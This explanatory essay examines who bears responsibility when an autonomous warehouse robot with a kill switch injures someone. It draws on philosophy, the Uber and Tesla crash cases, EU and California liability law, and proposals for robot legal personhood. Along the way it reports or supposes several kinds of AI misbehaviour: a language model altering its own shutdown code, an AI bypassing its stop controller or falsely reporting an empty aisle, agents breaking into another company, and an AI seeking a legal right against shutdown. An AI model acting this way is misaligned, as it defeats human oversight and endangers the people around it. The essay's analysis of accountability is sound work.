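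This argument is convincing up to a point, but "proper care" has no settled meaning for a machine that might work against its own safeguards. Two other optimists, Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, compare AI to bridges. A bridge occasionally collapses although everyone took reasonable precautions, and society accepts that nobody is to blame. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) reply that engineers know what reasonable precautions are for a bridge, whereas what counts as reasonable for AI is in dispute. This objection is weaker for stop buttons, because standards for emergency stops are decades old. A maker who fits only a software stop can't claim that nobody knew how to do better.

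Daniel Tigard's argument is more radical. As Danaher (2022) summarises it in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, either a human is responsible for what the machine did, so there is no gap, or no human is, so it is a mistake to demand that someone take the blame. This would be little comfort to the visitor with the broken wrist, who may want an explanation and compensation as well as someone to blame. Champagne (2025), in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, argues against Königs that a responsibility gap makes no sense if it troubles nobody. Their disagreement is partly about definitions, since Königs defines a gap as the absence of a responsible person, whether or not anyone minds.

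Danaher thinks that some responsibility gaps are welcome. A doctor with one ventilator and two dying patients will wrong somebody whichever patient gets it, and handing the choice to a machine could spare the doctor the burden. That may be true of triage, but it is little help with kill switches, because stopping a robot that is about to walk into someone rarely wrongs anybody.

### Four kinds of gap

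Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think people in this debate are wrong to treat responsibility as one thing. They distinguish four responsibility gaps, any of which could arise in the warehouse.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | The maker, the developer and the owner were all careful, but the robot hurt a visitor |
| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain what happened | The technician can't tell the visitor why the robot turned into that aisle |
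| Public accountability | A public body that can justify its decisions to citizens | A city rents the robots for its tunnels, and the supplier won't disclose how they work |
| Active responsibility | People who recognise their duty to prevent harm and are able to carry it out | The model's developers regard stopping the robot as the robot maker's problem |

All of these gaps can arise without a machine that learns. Large organisations produced them long before AI, because many people each contributed a little to the outcome. Matthias's point about learning after delivery wouldn't apply to a robot whose AI model stays the same between updates, but its maker might still be unable to explain what it did.

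A kill switch may prevent an injury, but it doesn't show why the robot moved, and pulling the battery could erase the robot's recent memory and any record of the reason. The warehouse should keep a log on a separate device that the AI can't edit.

### The nearest human

After an accident, one party often gets too much of the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people blame a human operator for the failure of an automated system that the operator could barely control. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the machine's reputation.

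Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators had to infer it from a different tank, which remained full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Their switches worked, but they lacked the information to use them correctly. Newspapers blamed human error, and even the presidential commission, which described wider failings at the plant, wrote that the equipment was good enough to have kept the accident minor "except for human failures".

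Elish also discusses Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Pilots of such highly automated aircraft mostly supervise a computer, but people still expect them to take over in the few situations it can't handle.

### What a kill switch does to blame

Matthias and Sparrow base their arguments on the fact that people can't predict what an autonomous machine will do. A hardwired stop works without such predictions, so anyone holding the warehouse robot's remote has some control over the robot, however unpredictable it is, and therefore a duty to use that control.

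A person has a duty to press the stop button only if they notice the danger, have time to act, are allowed to act and have a button that works. If any of these conditions is missing, the button gives only the appearance of control. Its holder may then be worse off than with no button, because after an accident people can ask why nobody pressed it. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes splitting the idea of a responsibility gap into problems of knowledge and mismatches of control. A button that its holder can't use in time is an example of such a mismatch.

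Suppose the visitor is kneeling 6 metres in front of the robot, which will reach them in 4.6 seconds. A technician in the aisle takes 1.5 seconds to react and press the remote, and the robot sits down within another 2 seconds, so the technician can prevent the injury. A supervisor in another city also has a stop button, but has no control over the outcome because opening the right camera feed alone takes 20 seconds.

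What if the technician presses the remote in time and the robot keeps walking? The technician deserves no blame, despite being the nearest human. Who does depends on why the stop failed:

- If the remote's battery was flat, the blame falls on whoever had the job of charging it, or on an owner who gave nobody that job.
- If a relay stuck despite proper maintenance, there may be nobody to blame. By Königs's definition this isn't a responsibility gap, because the robot's autonomy had nothing to do with it.
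- If the AI had changed the safety controller's settings over the network, the maker might say that nobody could have foreseen it.

A maker that says it couldn't have foreseen the AI's exact method has a weak excuse, because the maker only had to realise that the AI could reach the controller. In Palisade's robot-dog trial, a language model altered the code that was supposed to shut it down. Since then, makers can hardly call such behaviour unimaginable.

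Blame is harder to assign when nobody presses the button. A technician who saw the robot approaching the visitor and did nothing would bear some of the blame, though less if the owner had punished staff for needless stops. If the AI had reported that the aisle was empty, the technician may have had no reason to act. Sparrow similarly doubts that we can blame fighter pilots when the computer they rely on to tell friend from foe is wrong. In the warehouse, much of the blame would belong to whoever made the AI's report the only source of information about the robot.

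Giving remotes to several people makes it harder for the AI to talk its way out of a stop, but if nobody stops the robot, each person can say they expected someone else to do it. The owner can reduce this problem by letting anyone stop the robot but making one named person on each shift responsible for watching it.

Finally, suppose the maker knew that the AI could bypass the stop. If the maker told nobody, it was reckless, and neither the technician nor the owner did wrong by trusting the button. If the maker put a warning in the manual, it should still bear some of the blame, because the visitor in the aisle never read the manual and the maker could have fitted a stop that the AI couldn't reach. An owner who read the warning and ignored it should share that blame. Sparrow's argument is too generous to makers here. It suggests that responsibility passes to the owner, since he thinks that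 makers who acknowledge a limitation are no longer responsible when someone uses the machine anyway.

### Two crashes

Courts have already had to decide how much responsibility falls on a person who could have stopped a partly automated car. On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency, but had been looking at a phone.

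The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Vasquez's distraction was the probable cause, but it also criticised Uber. The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her, and its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while the computer was driving, and had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

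Elish opened her article with this crash before anyone had been charged, and the outcome largely matches her concern. Still, the brake worked, and an attentive driver would probably have had time to use it. If the outcome was unjust, it was because only Vasquez, who was at the wheel, was convicted of a crime, although Uber had given one person the tedious job of watching a car that seldom needed help and had removed a safeguard that might have made up for a lapse.

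*Benavides v. Tesla* ended differently. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. McGee dropped a phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo. Tesla argued that McGee was entirely at fault and had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had oversold Autopilot and let drivers use it on roads it wasn't designed for.

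In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put 67 per cent of the fault on McGee and 33 per cent on Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict. Tesla had said it would appeal, so the sums could still change.

Nyholm recounts that after an earlier fatal crash, in 2016, Tesla said the customer was "always in control and responsible". The Miami jury rejected the idea that a driver's ability to brake leaves the maker with no responsibility. A criminal court has to decide whether a particular defendant is guilty, while a civil jury can divide fault into percentages. Uber settled with Herzberg's family, so no jury had to decide the company's share. The two cases therefore don't show that attitudes to makers have hardened since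 2018.

### Compensation without blame

Product liability law avoids much of the philosophical argument, because an injured person can claim compensation for a defective product without showing that the maker was careless. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) updates these rules for software and AI. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, it covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older robots remain under the 1985 rules.

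DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) notes that the directive treats developers of software, including AI systems, as manufacturers, so the visitor with the broken wrist could have a claim against the developer of the robot's AI model as well as the company that built its legs. A court deciding whether the robot was defective must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after its sale. The maker of Matthias's galloping dog could not defend itself simply by saying the dog had taught itself to gallop.

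The injured person normally has to prove the defect, which is difficult when the evidence is inside a neural network. National Law Review's *EU Publishes New Product Liability Directive* (2024) describes a presumption that makes this easier. A court must presume that a product is defective if the maker fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctions in normal use. A robot that keeps walking after someone presses its emergency stop would probably meet the third condition, and often the second. The maker can try to rebut the presumption.

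Makers still have some defences under the directive. Unless a country has excluded this defence, they can argue that the defect could not have been discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time. A maker might try this if an AI found an entirely new way round a stop. It would be a poor defence for a stop that ran on the AI's own computer, because engineers already know about that weakness. Only people, not companies, can claim under the directive, so the warehouse owner would have to rely on its contract to recover the cost of the crushed racking.

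California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* lists the state's federation of labour unions among the supporters, and the industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce as opponents.

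California's AB 316 bars a robot maker from defending itself by arguing that the robot acted on its own. The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted". Defendants may still dispute that the AI caused the harm or that anyone could have foreseen it, and may argue that somebody else was at fault. A robot maker could therefore blame the technician who didn't press the shutdown button. The technician would then be what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over.

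The EU directive gives injured people better protection from this tactic. Suppose the visitor's losses are €400,000, and a court finds the maker 40 per cent at fault and the technician 60 per cent. Under the directive, a third party's contribution doesn't reduce the maker's liability to the visitor, so the visitor can claim the full €400,000 from the maker, which may then try to recover part of it from the technician's employer. If the visitor could claim only the maker's share, as with the compensation the Miami jury awarded against Tesla, the maker would owe €160,000 and the visitor would have to pursue somebody else for the remaining €240,000.

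### Foreseeability and the suit against OpenAI

AB 316 leaves foreseeability open, so future cases may depend on what a developer should have expected its AI to do. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times's *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

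OpenAI's own account may help the state, because staff had noticed the agents' messages to each other weeks earlier. OpenAI could reply that noticing forbidden messages did not mean it could foresee a break-in at another company. A court would then have to decide how precisely a developer must foresee the harm. Developers of unpredictable systems will nearly always escape responsibility if they must have been able to predict the particular attack, but rarely if they only had to realise that agents with hacking skills might get out and damage something. The broader test is more sensible, just as a robot maker can be responsible for an injury without knowing in advance which visitor its robot will hit.

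It is less clear whether AB 316 will matter in this case. The ban covers claims that an AI harmed "the plaintiff", but the agents entered the systems of a company, Hugging Face, not those of the state of California.

The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in the US Congress, would go further by making developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). This could spare an injured person much of the argument about what the developer intended. For the warehouse robot, it might also shift too much responsibility to the model's developer. A robot maker that lets a model rewrite the robot's stop software has made its own mistake, however badly the model behaves, and should share the liability.

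### Robots as legal persons

Some people have proposed making the machine legally responsible. Companies are already legal persons that can own property, sign contracts and pay damages. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic person" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, so that they could compensate people for damage they cause. The following year, more than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea, and by 2020 the Parliament had decided that AI systems did not need legal personality. Idaho and Utah have since passed laws against granting it.

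In Danaher's summary, the philosopher Christian List makes a more careful case for holding machines responsible. We hold companies responsible as groups, beyond the responsibility of any one employee, and List thinks it may be plausible to treat some AI systems similarly. But a fine works on a company because its owners lose money and its managers can change how it behaves. A fine on a robot would work only through the people who own or build it, and a court can already fine them.

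The main practical objection to making robots legal persons is that a robot has only the assets somebody gives it. If the maker set up each warehouse robot as a legal person with €50,000 and no other party were liable, the visitor with €400,000 of losses would be left €350,000 short. The maker would have limited its own liability and have less reason to pay for a better stop mechanism. Compulsory insurance would compensate the visitor without creating a new kind of legal person. Nyholm describes a similar proposal for automated cars, in which all users would share the cost through insurance or a tax.

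Santoni de Sio and Mecacci see electronic personhood as a possible case of "legal solutionism", the hope that a new legal rule alone can fix a problem that also requires people to change their behavior. Paying the injured visitor does not explain the accident or make the next robot safer. If people felt that the robot had answered for the injury, the engineers might feel less need to answer for it themselves.

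Legal personhood could also interfere with the kill switch. A legal person can have duties without having every human right, so a law could make a robot pay damages and still let anyone switch it off. But legal persons can usually go to court to defend their interests. If an AI's lawyers could seek an order against its shutdown, the AI could lawfully resist being switched off, which engineers have tried to prevent. Any law that gave an AI legal personhood would therefore have to exclude a right to stay switched on.
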